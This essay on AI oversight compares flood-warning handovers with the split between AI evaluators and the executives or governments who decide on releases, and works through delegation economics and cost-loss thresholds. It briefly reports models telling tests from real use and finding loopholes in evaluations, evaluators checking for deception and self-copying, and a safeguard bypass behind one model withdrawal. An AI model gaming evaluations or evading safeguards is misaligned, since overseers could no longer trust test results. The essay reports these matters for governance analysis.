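# Technical expertise on AI risk and the authority to act on it

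## Who detects a risk, who warns of it and who may act

Protecting people from a large hazard requires technical knowledge of the danger and the authority to order a response, and these often belong to different people. When a levee broke in Kent, Washington, for example, the National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning based on the location of the breach, the likely path of the water and reports from county crews at the scene. It did not order an evacuation. FOX 13 Seattle, in *Kent, WA mayor says NWS alert worsened panic during levee breach*, quoted its spokesperson as saying that "evacuation notices do not come from the NWS". The city had planned to send evacuation messages to a much smaller area. Mayor Dana Ralph later complained that the broad federal warning had caused panic and traffic jams, so that trucks carrying equipment to the levee needed police escorts.

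Researchers test an AI model for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. Someone else, usually a company executive and occasionally a government minister, decides whether to release it to customers. The researchers may have no authority to stop the release, and the executive or minister may be unable to tell a serious finding from a trivial one. Anyone designing an oversight system has to decide how these people will work together.

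### Six functions

Six pieces of work lie between the first sign of a danger and a response on the ground:

- Detect: notice the sign. In Kent, county crews saw the breach.
- Assess: estimate how likely harm is and how bad it would be.
- Warn: tell the people at risk, or the people responsible for them, in a form they can use.
- Set the acceptable risk: say how much chance of how much harm is worth living with, given what a response would cost.
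- Decide: choose a response and order it.
- Carry out: close the road, mend the levee, switch off the model.

The step of setting the acceptable risk is easy to miss because an official can do it without saying so when deciding whether to act. Evacuating people for a flood that never comes is expensive, but people may die if a flood comes and they haven't been evacuated, so somebody has to decide how likely a flood must be to justify evacuation. Scolobig, Potter and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Warning with Decision and Action*, assign this decision to the agencies that respond to a warning. They also describe a flood siren that sounds when an upstream river gauge passes a critical level. The siren detects the risk and warns of it without human involvement at the time, but the person who chose the critical level beforehand made a judgment about acceptable risk.

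A warning body is an organisation that detects and assesses a risk and tells others about it. The decision authority is the person or body with the legal or contractual right to order a response. The handover is the point at which the warning passes from one to the other. In the United States, the weather service hands over to the local officials responsible for alerting the public, according to the National Research Council's *The National Weather Service and Flash Floods* (2005). The service's flash flood warnings can also go straight to people's phones. In Kent, many people acted on the warning before any official had ordered them to do anything.

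One body can perform several of these functions. Kent's city government planned to send its own alerts, and its crews also worked on the levee. An AI company can perform all six. Its staff discover a dangerous ability in a model and estimate what it could lead to, and its management then decides what to do under a risk policy the company wrote itself. Twelve companies published or updated such policies in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

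### What "separation" can mean

Proposals to separate expertise from authority can mean different things. Some may call for separate people within the same organisation. Scolobig and colleagues give the example of infrastructure operators, where an in-house emergency manager issues the emergency order and an operations department carries it out. An AI company may likewise separate the staff who test a model from the executive who releases it. The same firm still pays them all, so this separation protects the testers' judgment only as far as the firm allows.

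Separate organisations are a stronger arrangement, as with the weather service and the city of Kent. Legal powers may also be separated, with the law letting one body investigate and warn but reserving the right to give orders for another. When the British government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 (since renamed the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI), it stated in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the institute was not a regulator and would not be responsible for release decisions. The European Union instead placed testing and enforcement in one organisation, the AI Office, which is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, explains that the office has a safety unit to evaluate models and can also demand information from developers and impose sanctions.

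Assigning these roles to separate organisations does not guarantee that their powers are clear. HeraldNet asked officials in Washington State who could order an evacuation and got conflicting answers. On one account, the incident commander at the scene decides and everyone else in the county treats the decision as an order, but the county executive can also declare an evacuation while a governor's emergency proclamation is in force. A spokesperson for King County's emergency management department said that only the executive can issue an evacuation recommendation. Another interviewee, citing legal advice to the local fire service, said that every fire district in the state has the right to designate evacuation zones. With this much disagreement, several authorities may believe they can order an evacuation, but in an emergency none may do so because each assumes that another will.

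### The points at which someone could say stop

AI risk comes from an industrial process that people run and can interrupt at several stages. Floods are different because nobody can stop a storm, so the response consists mainly of moving people and holding back water.

A general-purpose AI model is software that can perform many kinds of task, from writing text to operating a computer. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats frontier models as a subset of general-purpose ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses "frontier" a little more widely, to include leading models in specialised fields and systems built on them, and sets no fixed threshold for size or computing power. Under either definition, the models that count as frontier change as the technology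 advances, so whoever keeps a list of them is making a technical assessment.

Developers train these models by running an algorithm that adjusts a vast number of connection strengths, called weights, to reduce the model's mistakes on examples. A training run is one stretch of this computation. Someone could refuse to start a run or halt it partway, at a financial cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The report also finds that recent gains have come increasingly from further training after the initial stage and from extra computation while the model is in use. Letting the first run finish therefore does not settle how capable the model will eventually become.

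An evaluation is a test of what a model can do and how it behaves. The UK government lists properties that its institute would examine, including whether a model could help an attacker, how well its safeguards hold, and whether it might deceive its operators or copy itself. An evaluation does not itself halt any activity, but the arrival of its results is an obvious time for somebody to do so. The institute does not aim to certify any system as safe, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations. A worrying result is therefore stronger evidence of danger than a reassuring result is of safety.

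Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model before, or instead of, offering it to anyone outside. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, report that developers increasingly use highly capable models in this way to automate AI research, with limited external oversight. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that governments and the public generally cannot see internal deployment, whereas drug companies submit their trial protocols to the US regulator before testing begins. Everyone who could order a halt at this stage may work for the developer.

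*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes several ways to release a model, or make it available to others, including gradual release and hosted access, where customers use a model that runs on computers the provider controls. A developer can withdraw a hosted model later, but nobody can recall an "open-weight" model, whose weights have been published for anyone to download. An authority can therefore stop an open-weight model only before publication. If it needs a month to consider a warning, it may be too late to do so, though it could still act on a hosted model.

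### Who knows and who can act

Company researchers usually know a new model earliest and best, and some of them warn in public. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. His figure is a personal judgment about the future, not a test result on a particular model. Outside evaluators independently check the models that companies let them access. Government institutes can also use secret national security knowledge, but they too may depend on companies for access. LBC relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from UK AISI. Academics collect and weigh the published evidence, which reaches them later.

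"Frontier AI has no single centre of control", according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). Company executives and boards can hold back their own models. Ministers can issue orders where the law allows, and can also make requests. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Regulators can enforce statutory duties. Courts can overturn other authorities' orders, as a US judge did with a Pentagon directive against Anthropic, reported in Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026).

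The same person can have both the technical expertise and the authority to act, as when the head of a company is also one of its leading scientists. More often, experts have to inform the people who can act. In November 2026, UK AISI wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to control them, and he responded by calling for an international agreement (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*, The Straits Times).

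### Two errors

The handover from technical experts to decision-makers can fail even when everyone involved is competent. A sound warning may reach the decision authority and lead to no action, or the authority may give an order without a sound technical finding behind it. "Sound" here means reasonable given what people could conclude at the time. A forecaster who gives a 40 per cent chance of flooding has not erred merely because the river stays in its banks, and an official who orders an evacuation based on that forecast has not necessarily erred either.

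The flood in Kerr County, Texas, on 4 July 2025 looks like a case of a warning without a response. Murphy and Vertuno (2025) report in *Texas officials face scrutiny over lack of evacuation orders before deadly flooding* that the weather service issued a flood watch at 1:18 p.m. on 3 July and sent increasingly urgent messages overnight, urging people to move to higher ground. At 4:03 a.m. it warned of catastrophic damage and a severe threat to life. The city manager of Kerrville was jogging by the river at about that time and noticed nothing wrong, but by 5:20 the water had almost cut him off. Two days later the authorities counted at least 59 dead in the county. The chief meteorologist of AccuWeather, a private forecasting company, said that evacuations could apparently have gone ahead.

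This sequence makes the case look clearer than it is. The afternoon watch forecast 5 to 7 inches of rain, while local officials said that months' worth of rain fell and that nobody saw it coming. A press account from the same weekend cannot establish whether the 4:03 warning left enough time to evacuate the summer camps along the river. The county's earlier decision about sirens is easier to judge. Some six or seven years before the flood, it considered a siren system for the river and dropped the idea because of the expense. The county had in effect decided how much flood risk to accept years before there was a storm to forecast.

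A US government order may illustrate the opposite error. On 12 June 2026 the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it cut off every user. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter contained no specific details of the national security concern. It understood that the concern was about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and that this method had exposed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers and stated that several less capable models had identified the same flaws.

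This account comes from Anthropic, whose products the order removed from the market. According to the government, as reported in Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026), a trusted partner had found a way to give Fable the far greater capabilities of Mythos. Anthropic also strengthened its safeguards before the controls ended on 30 June, so the partner had evidently found something worth fixing. It is harder to say whether the finding justified withdrawing both models, and there was no agreed standard for judging that. Anthropic wrote that there was no accepted rule for when governments should act on such a finding, and Gold likewise pointed to the lack of a consistent regulatory framework. Amazon's researchers detected the weakness, the government ordered the withdrawal and Anthropic carried it out, but nobody had set an acceptable level of risk beforehand. Anthropic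 argued that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts.

Measures that reduce one of the two errors can increase the other. If a warning automatically compels action, fewer warnings will go unanswered, but a weak finding can shut down something harmless. If the authority demands more proof, it will give fewer groundless orders but will sometimes act too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which early action may be ineffective or harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Those who design the rules cannot remove the dilemma, but they can decide in advance which error to risk more for each kind of harm.

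Some design decisions have to come before others. The first is whether experts should advise or decide, and the second is who sets the acceptable level of risk. A designer can then assign the warning and response roles before an emergency, work out how long the handover between them may take, and say whether the authority must explain itself when it refuses a recommendation. The case for giving experts a stop power, meaning a right to halt an activity without first persuading someone else, depends on how much those rules would still let the authority delay or fail to respond. For AI, the answers then have to fit the powers that companies and public bodies actually hold before anyone can draft an oversight body and test it.

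## Deciding whether experts should advise or decide

Most oversight systems let experts advise and leave the decision to someone else. For example, a forecaster warns the mayor about a flood, and the mayor orders the evacuation. People defend this division on several grounds, but even the good ones leave open how much an expert should be free to decide alone.

### Why experts seldom hold the power to decide

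The most common defence of limiting experts to advice is that evacuating a town or blocking a product burdens people who never chose the expert and cannot vote her out. When Kerr County dropped its flood sirens because of the expense, residents could at least punish the officials responsible at the next election. But an elected body can give experts the authority to decide and keep the power to revoke it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call this "contingent delegation" and give the example of a president, who has authority over certain decisions but can lose it through impeachment. The democratic argument is also weak inside an AI company, where nobody elected the executive who overrules the safety staff. The executive may answer to shareholders, but a dangerous model could also harm other people.

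Experts also have interests. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) discusses the example of public budgets. A spending agency knows better than the treasury how well a programme will run locally, but it also tends to want a larger budget, especially when the economic outlook is good. An AI developer's researchers may be in a similar position if a release would raise their pay or reputation. This is a good reason to put some check on experts, but a weaker reason to give the decision to somebody else, who will have interests too. For example, a mayor who wants to avoid a traffic jam before an election is not obviously a better judge than a forecaster who is afraid of missing a flood.

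A stronger objection is that experts have narrow jobs, and someone responsible for one kind of harm will tend to neglect the others. In Kent, the weather service estimated where the water would go, but the city had to get its trucks through the traffic. An expert body could hire people with wider experience, but it would then have to weigh harms that its technical staff understand no better than anyone else.

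Experts may prefer to advise because they expect the decision-maker to take the blame. But advising protects them poorly. The mayor blamed the weather service for the panic in Kent even though it had not ordered an evacuation. Politicians may also like having an adviser to blame when a decision goes wrong. Fear of blame helps explain why both sides accept the arrangement, but it does not show that the arrangement leads to good decisions.

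The remaining reason is access, which matters a great deal for AI. A company may show more to a body that cannot punish it. A model by Aghion and Tirole gives this idea some theoretical support. In it, a subordinate can share information that makes it easier for a superior to investigate. If their aims differ enough, the subordinate keeps quiet, because a superior who knows more will overrule him more often. Someone the superior cannot overrule has less to lose by talking.

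UK AISI is not a regulator, yet Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from the institute, so a lack of regulatory power evidently does not guarantee access. The EU's AI Office can legally demand information and therefore depends less on companies' goodwill, but a company forced to answer may volunteer nothing beyond what it is asked.

### Four arrangements compared

Economists have studied whether experts should advise or decide, using a case simple enough to calculate. The right action is a number between 0 and 1. For a new AI model, 0 might mean keeping it inside the company and 1 the widest release anyone is considering. Before anyone investigates, every value is equally likely. The expert then learns the right action exactly, while the decision authority still knows only the range.

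The authority's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the right one, so an error of 0.2 is four times as bad as an error of 0.1. The expert prefers an action higher than the right one by a fixed amount, b, which everyone knows. If b is 0.1 and the right action is 0.5, she wants 0.6.

Without advice, the authority's best choice is the midpoint, 1/2. Its average loss is then the average of (x − 1/2)² over all x from 0 to 1, which is 1/12, or about 0.0833.

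When the expert only advises, the authority is free to ignore her. If the authority took her figure at face value, she would add b to it. The authority would expect this and subtract b, so she would exaggerate more, and precise figures would soon be worthless. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that coarser advice remains informative. In equilibrium, where neither side could gain by behaving differently, the expert reports only which of several intervals contains the right action, and the authority chooses the middle of that interval.

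Jain and Roy show that when an expert has an upward bias of b, each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The intervals have to fit between 0 and 1, so a strongly biased expert can make few distinctions. Two intervals are possible only if b is below 1/4, and three only if it is below 1/12.

At b = 0.1 there are two intervals, from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1. The authority chooses 0.15 when the expert reports "low" and 0.65 when she reports "high". An expert who knows that the right action is 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between these choices, so she is indifferent. She prefers to report "low" if the right action is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. The average loss within an interval is its length squared, divided by 12. Weighting each interval by its length gives an overall average loss of (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 = 0.0308. At b = 0.3 the authority cannot trust even a report of "low"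 or "high", so it chooses 1/2 and has an average loss of 0.0833, the same as with no expert.

Under full delegation, the expert decides and overshoots by her bias, b, every time. The resulting loss is b², which is 0.0100 at the smaller bias and 0.0900 at the larger.

The last arrangement is delegation with a cap, in which the expert chooses any action up to a fixed limit. Economists have analysed such limits since work by Bengt Holmström in the 1970s. The best cap here is 1 − b. If the cap is c, the expert hits it whenever the right action is above c − b. The best single action for those cases is the average of the right actions, (c − b + 1)/2, and setting c equal to that average gives c = 1 − b.

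When b = 0.1, the cap is 0.9. In the 80 per cent of cases where the right action is below 0.8, the expert overshoots by 0.1 and the loss is 0.01. In the other 20 per cent, she chooses 0.9, which is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The average loss in those cases is a third as large, so the overall average is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.01/3 = 0.0087. When b = 0.3, the cap is 0.7 and applies in 60 per cent of cases, so the overall average is 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.09/3 = 0.0540.

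| Arrangement | Average loss | b = 0.1 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 1/12 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| Advice only | depends on the number of intervals | 0.0308 | 0.0833 |
| Full delegation | b² | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |
| Delegation capped at 1 − b | b² − 4b³/3 | 0.0087 | 0.0540 |

Capped delegation has the lowest loss at both levels of bias. Advice wastes most of the expert's knowledge, because she cannot credibly say anything precise. Full delegation uses all her knowledge but lets her bias affect every decision. A cap keeps her precision over the lower part of the range and reduces the loss from her bias by two thirds in the upper part. At b = 0.1, the cap hardly improves on full delegation because it rarely applies.

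Full delegation is better than pure advice whenever b is below about 0.29. This agrees with Dessein's more general finding in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that delegating is better unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the authority's uncertainty. The 0.0900 in the table assumes that the expert may choose actions above 1. If actions cannot exceed 1, the loss from full delegation is b² − 2b³/3, or 0.0720 at b = 0.3, and delegation is better than advice at that value too.

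The cap works only if the authority keeps its word. When the expert chooses an action below the cap, the authority can work out exactly the right action by subtracting b, and it will be tempted to do so. An expert who expects this correction will stop choosing honestly, and the problem of exaggeration and coarse reports will return. An expert body is therefore advisory if a minister may revise each of its decisions, even if the statute gives it the power to decide.

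If the authority cannot bind itself, it can recover some of the loss by having the expert report to a neutral mediator, who recommends an action that the authority remains free to reject. By Jain and Roy's formula, the loss under the best mediation is b(1 − b)/3. At b = 0.1 this is 0.0300, hardly better than direct advice. At b = 0.3 it is 0.0700, which is a real improvement on advice that carries no information but still much worse than the cap.

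### What the result depends on

The authority has to know the expert's bias to set the right cap, but in practice it will be guessing. If it sets the cap at 0.9, believing that b is 0.1, when b is really 0.3, the loss is 0.0633. That is worse than the 0.0540 it could have achieved with the right cap, but better than any of the uncapped arrangements. If it makes the opposite mistake and sets a cap of 0.7 on an expert whose bias is only 0.1, the loss is 0.0153, which is more than it would have lost with no cap but half what it would have lost by relying on her advice. Limited delegation can therefore still be justified when the authority's estimate of the bias is moderately wrong. An error about its direction is more serious, because a cap on release does not restrain an expert who is too cautious.

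An organisation can also try to reduce the expert's bias. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026) considers training, screening, internal controls and governance procedures as ways to do this. The loss under full delegation is b², so halving the bias from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts that loss by three quarters, to 0.0025. The loss under pure advice also falls, to 0.0159, because the expert can now credibly distinguish three intervals instead of two.

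The calculation also assumes that every right action between 0 and 1 is equally likely, but nobody has a long enough record of past frontier models to support that. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges each rule by the largest loss it could produce. When b is no greater than 1/2, no fixed set of permitted actions can guarantee a loss below b², and full delegation guarantees a loss no greater than b². The cap of 1 − b has the same worst-case loss, so it has no advantage over full delegation on this test.

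He and colleagues get a better guarantee by setting the expert's limits at random. She can always take a low default action, and the draw may also allow her a range of higher actions. A gap separates that range from the default, so she leaves the default only when the facts call for a big change. At b = 0.3, their formula gives a worst-case loss of about 0.0815 instead of 0.0900. The same rule is still best when the authority knows only an upper limit on the bias. But the gain is small, and it is hard to imagine a regulator defending a lottery to decide what a company may release. In practice, an authority that has no idea how likely the different cases are has little reason to prefer a cap to full delegation when the bias is moderate.

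Real experts, including AI evaluators, don't know the right action exactly. Full delegation is better than ignoring the expert only if her knowledge reduces the average squared error by more than b². At b = 0.1, her knowledge must remove at least 12 per cent of the authority's initial uncertainty, measured as variance, which is a modest requirement. At b = 0.3, delegating even to an expert with perfect knowledge would be worse than ignoring her, unless the authority limited her choices.

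Advice performs poorly largely because of the assumption that the authority cannot check what the expert tells it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes this approach from another line of work in which experts can withhold information but cannot lie. Only some claims about AI risk can be checked. Anthropic could check part of Amazon's report on Fable by running other models, but nobody can check Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction in the same way. If the authority can reproduce a finding and knows which tests the expert ran, it can treat a missing result as suspicious. Spending money on verification may then do as much good as transferring power to the expert, with less political difficulty.

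Some experts want the same outcome whatever they find. A release manager, for example, might always want to release. She will choose the top of any range she is given, so the authority learns nothing about the facts from her choice. According to *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022), setting a permitted range then fails altogether, and an arrangement with a veto works better. Dessein assumes that the expert does respond to the facts, and finds that a veto usually harms the authority unless the conflict is extreme. These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of expert. A veto is worth keeping over experts who want the same outcome regardless of the evidence, but it mostly discourages other experts from using what they know.

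Finally, the table describes a single decision, whereas an evaluation institute will review many models. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, study an authority that faces a series of biased agents indefinitely. When the bias is small, the best scheme again lets the agent decide up to a threshold. Repetition also gives the authority a reason to keep its promises, because overruling one expert may make the next one less frank. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, show that the best limit is a single permitted interval when the expert's preferences are close enough to the authority's. If the expert is strongly opposed, the authority might need something more complicated than a cap.

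### How the right to decide affects the effort to learn

The models so far take the expert's knowledge as given, but someone has to acquire it. Aghion and Tirole ask how the right to decide affects the effort put into acquiring it. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A superior with too many decisions to study will approve whatever the subordinate proposes. A minister with no technical staff may have full formal authority over an AI model's release but very little real authority.

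In their model, both parties can investigate a set of possible projects. The authority learns the facts with probability E and the expert with probability e, and each further increase in either probability takes more effort. If the authority keeps the decision, it chooses its favourite project when it is informed and otherwise accepts the expert's proposal. On average, that proposal is worth a fraction α of the authority's best outcome. Taking that best outcome as 1, the authority expects E + (1 − E)eα, minus the burden of its own effort. If it hands over the decision, the expert chooses first and the authority expects eα + (1 − e)E, again minus the burden of its own effort. The expert then works harder because nobody can overrule her, while the authority has less reason to investigate.

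Suppose, for example, that the expert's best outcome is also worth 1 to her, and that the effort needed for a chance E of learning the facts costs the authority E², while a chance e costs the expert 0.625e². If each party's favourite project is worth 0.8 to the other, handing over the decision raises the expert's chance of learning the facts from 0.59 to 0.71. The authority's own chance falls from 0.26 to 0.15, but its expected benefit after costs rises from 0.54 to 0.59. If each project is worth only 0.5 to the other party, the expert's chance rises from 0.50 to 0.75 and the authority ends up with 0.39 either way. With less agreement than that, the authority should keep the decision. Different effort costs would move the break-even point but would not remove the general trade-off.

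Aghion and Tirole also describe an exception, in which giving the expert the decision can make her less diligent. This can happen when she is able to choose, without investigating, an option that she already likes and the authority dislikes. A safety body with an unlimited right to refuse releases is in roughly this position, since it can refuse every release without running a test. Aghion and Tirole's remedy is to rule out the easy option in advance or let the authority veto it. Requiring an AI safety body to produce a specific finding before it refuses a release would serve much the same purpose.

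In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), Alesina and Tabellini consider which tasks suit appointed officials and which suit elected politicians. In their model, officials want to look competent to their professional peers, and politicians want enough votes to stay in office. Officials are the better choice for technical tasks in which ability matters more than effort, or when people are very unsure whether the policymaker has that ability. The answer is ambiguous for tasks that redistribute costs and benefits, though politicians will want to keep those. Testing whether a model can help someone attack a power grid is a technical task. Deciding whether customers should wait six months for a useful product so that others are safer also involves redistribution, so the case for leaving that decision to testers is much weaker.

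An authority may refuse to hand over a decision even when it would gain by doing so. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, tested this with a laboratory game in which a player who holds the right to decide can pass it to another player, and both choose how much effort to put in. Many participants kept the right even when giving it up would have made them more money, which suggests that people value control for its own sake. In a lecture on an earlier version of this work, Fehr (2010) reported that more loss-averse people were also more likely to hold on to authority.

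The experiment also found that the players in control put in more effort than would have earned them the most money. Many subordinates put in too little, although they too could earn money by trying, and Fehr reported that a substantial minority made no effort at all. Staff at a government institute, unlike players in a laboratory game, may care about the work itself and about their professional reputation. Still, the result is a reason to be suspicious when a chief executive or minister insists on keeping every decision, because the person who has to agree to delegate may be the one who most overvalues control.

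### Experts who lean towards release and experts who lean towards caution

For AI, the design has to deal with biases in both directions. A developer's scientists may want a wider release than the facts justify, because they want people to use their work or because a competitor is about to publish. Safety specialists may want a narrower one, since a disaster would count against them while the benefits of a release would go to someone else. Nobody has measured either bias on a scale like the one in the model, and individuals will differ, but the theory suggests how the limits should differ for the two groups.

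When the people deciding lean towards release, the authority should set an upper limit on how widely they can release a model. It could let a developer's staff decide on restricted releases and require outside approval for the widest ones. People who lean towards caution need a lower limit instead. A safety body with a cautious bias of 0.1 could choose any level of release down to 0.1, but would need the authority's agreement to go lower. By symmetry, the average loss is again 0.0087. In practice, the body might be able to restrict who uses a model, or delay it by a few weeks, but not ban it outright.

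These limits need not stay fixed. Jain and Roy argue mainly that news can change how far apart the parties' preferences are. In their example, good news about demand makes a regional manager want to expand by even more than headquarters does. When delegation is capped, headquarters benefits most from learning that the conflict has grown, because it then knows when to reduce the manager's discretion. An AI company's board might likewise allow its product team less freedom in the weeks before a rival's launch.

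The harm from a mistake also depends on whether someone can undo it. Under Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation, the expert can act without prior approval, and the superior can stop the activity later at some cost. This suits a hosted model but not an open-weight one, because published weights cannot be recalled. The authority should therefore set a much tighter limit in advance on any decision to publish weights.

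The biggest difficulty is that "bias" in these models means distance from what the authority wants, which may not be what is best for the public. Suppose a company's chief executive leans towards release by 0.3 more than the public interest warrants, and its safety team leans towards caution by 0.1 too much. If each had full knowledge, the public would lose 0.09 if the executive decided and only 0.01 if the team did. But if the executive had to rely on the team's knowledge, their preferences would be 0.4 apart, and the rule that was best for him would leave the team a free choice in only a fifth of cases. The delegation that suits a company best can therefore still give its safety staff far too little power from everybody else's point of view.

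The squared loss also builds in the judgment that a release too wide by 0.2 is as bad as one too narrow by 0.2. If the wide release might help somebody start an epidemic and the narrow one only costs the company sales, the cap should be lower than 1 − b. How much lower depends on how many lost sales are worth accepting for a given reduction in the chance of an epidemic. A biologist can estimate that chance, but her training does not cover how many lost sales to accept for reducing it.

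## Separating the estimate of risk from the choice of how much risk to accept

Weather economists have a simple rule, the "cost-loss" model, for turning an estimate of risk into a decision. For example, a highway agency that expects ice can pay to grit the road, or save the money and risk accidents. *Predictability and economic value* traces the model to work by Ångström in 1922. It is useful for AI because it separates the part of the decision a forecaster can supply from the parts that have to come from somebody else.

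### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that acting costs C, that the harm would cost L, and that acting prevents a share e of it. The probability of harm if nobody acts is p. Doing nothing then has an expected cost of pL. Acting costs C for certain and leaves an expected loss of p(1 − e)L. Acting is cheaper when C + p(1 − e)L is less than pL, which simplifies to:

p > C/(eL)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, meaning the probability of harm above which a response is worth its cost.

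Suppose a company is about to release a model, and its evaluators suspect that criminals could use it to shut down payment systems. Delaying the release by three months would cost $50 million, and a successful attack would do $10 billion of damage. If the delay would prevent all of the harm, the action threshold, meaning the probability of a successful attack above which the delay is worth its cost, is 50 million divided by 10 billion, or 0.5 per cent. If it would prevent only half, perhaps because a rival will release a similar model in the meantime, the threshold is 1 per cent.

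These are low thresholds. A company that always held at a risk of exactly 0.5 per cent would find that 199 holds in 200 had been unnecessary, so a run of false alarms would not mean that the rule had failed.

Now suppose the evaluators can only say that the probability is between 0.1 and 2 per cent. If the hold prevents all of the harm, then at 0.1 per cent it saves an expected $10 million, which is $40 million less than it costs. At 2 per cent it saves an expected $200 million, which is $150 million more than it costs. The threshold lies inside the range, so the rule recommends releasing at the low end and holding at the high end.

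The company could take the midpoint, 1.05 per cent, and hold. But when the top of a range is 20 times the bottom, it is just as reasonable to take the geometric mean, 0.45 per cent, and release. A cautious company might plan for 2 per cent and hold. Another might compare its worst possible mistakes and hold, because a needless delay wastes at most $40 million while a wrong release loses up to $150 million. If the hold prevents only half of the harm, those figures become $45 million and $50 million, and the comparison only slightly favours holding.

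Testing the model will not show which of these methods is right. The evaluators should say if they think one end of the range is more likely. The choice then belongs to the decision authority, or to whoever set the acceptable risk on its behalf, because someone has to be accountable for both the $50 million and the $10 billion. If the evaluators report only "0.45 per cent", they have in effect decided to release the model, and the executive who signs the release may not realise it.

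The authority can also pay for more evidence. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 2 per cent, a test that showed which figure was correct would be worth up to $20 million. Without the test, the company's best choice is to hold, which costs $50 million. With it, the company would hold only if the risk were 2 per cent, and its average expected cost would be $30 million.

### Facts and value judgements in the rule

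| Input | What evidence can help establish | What somebody has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm, p | How often the model completes an attack in tests, and how many people might try one | Which tests to run, and how to allow for what nobody tested |
| Share prevented, e | How well safeguards work, and how soon rivals will catch up | How far to rely on rivals' behaviour |
| Loss, L | Likely deaths, injuries and damage | How to weigh a death against money, and whose losses count |
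| Cost, C | Lost sales and delayed research | Whether to include what customers lose by waiting |

Whose losses count can matter more than the evaluators' findings. If the company would have to pay only $500 million of the $10 billion, its own threshold rises from 0.5 to 10 per cent. The evaluators' entire range is then below the threshold, so the company releases the model. Counting all of society's losses can also weaken the case for a hold. If customers would lose $150 million by waiting, the full cost of the hold is $200 million and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 2 per cent.

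The rule also assumes that people can quantify the consequences and that the user is risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the long-run average expense. Risk neutrality is reasonable for a highway agency that makes the same decision every winter night. A country that might suffer one enormous disaster cannot average that loss over many decisions. If it considers a single $10 billion disaster as bad as $30 billion of small losses, its threshold falls to about 0.17 per cent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* considers cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to such uncertain, safety-critical decisions, partly because it handles harms that have no price badly. One alternative is to test each option against many plausible futures, as climate planners do, but nobody has much experience using this method for frontier AI.

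The technical column of the table contains value judgements too. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attempts in a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracting the harm that would happen without AI. Its baseline is an estimated $500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. The larger figure includes spending on defence, and the smaller one excludes crimes not reported to the FBI. An analyst therefore has to decide what counts as harm before measuring it, and that decision can change the baseline by a factor of 30.

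The right way to treat uncertainty also depends on what the estimate is for. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that a risk model covers only some of the ways harm could happen, so its result may be closer to a lower bound than to a central estimate. This may be good enough for deciding which safeguard to build first, but the paper suggests cautious assumptions and upper-bound estimates for enforcing a limit. An evaluator therefore needs to know how somebody will use the estimate before deciding how cautious to be.

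The baseline for comparing risk is also a choice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that many developers estimate "marginal risk", the amount of risk a model adds to a baseline, which may be human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. If each new model is 10 per cent riskier than the last, every release may look acceptable, but the total risk nearly doubles after seven releases.

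### Different tasks, but not necessarily different organisations

American regulators faced the same difficulty with chemicals. In the early 1980s people disputed federal decisions on saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde insulation and many other substances, and Congress provided for a study of how agencies assessed such risks. The study led to the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book. The Red Book defines risk assessment as describing the likely health effects of exposure to a substance, and risk management as weighing those effects against the other consequences of regulating it.

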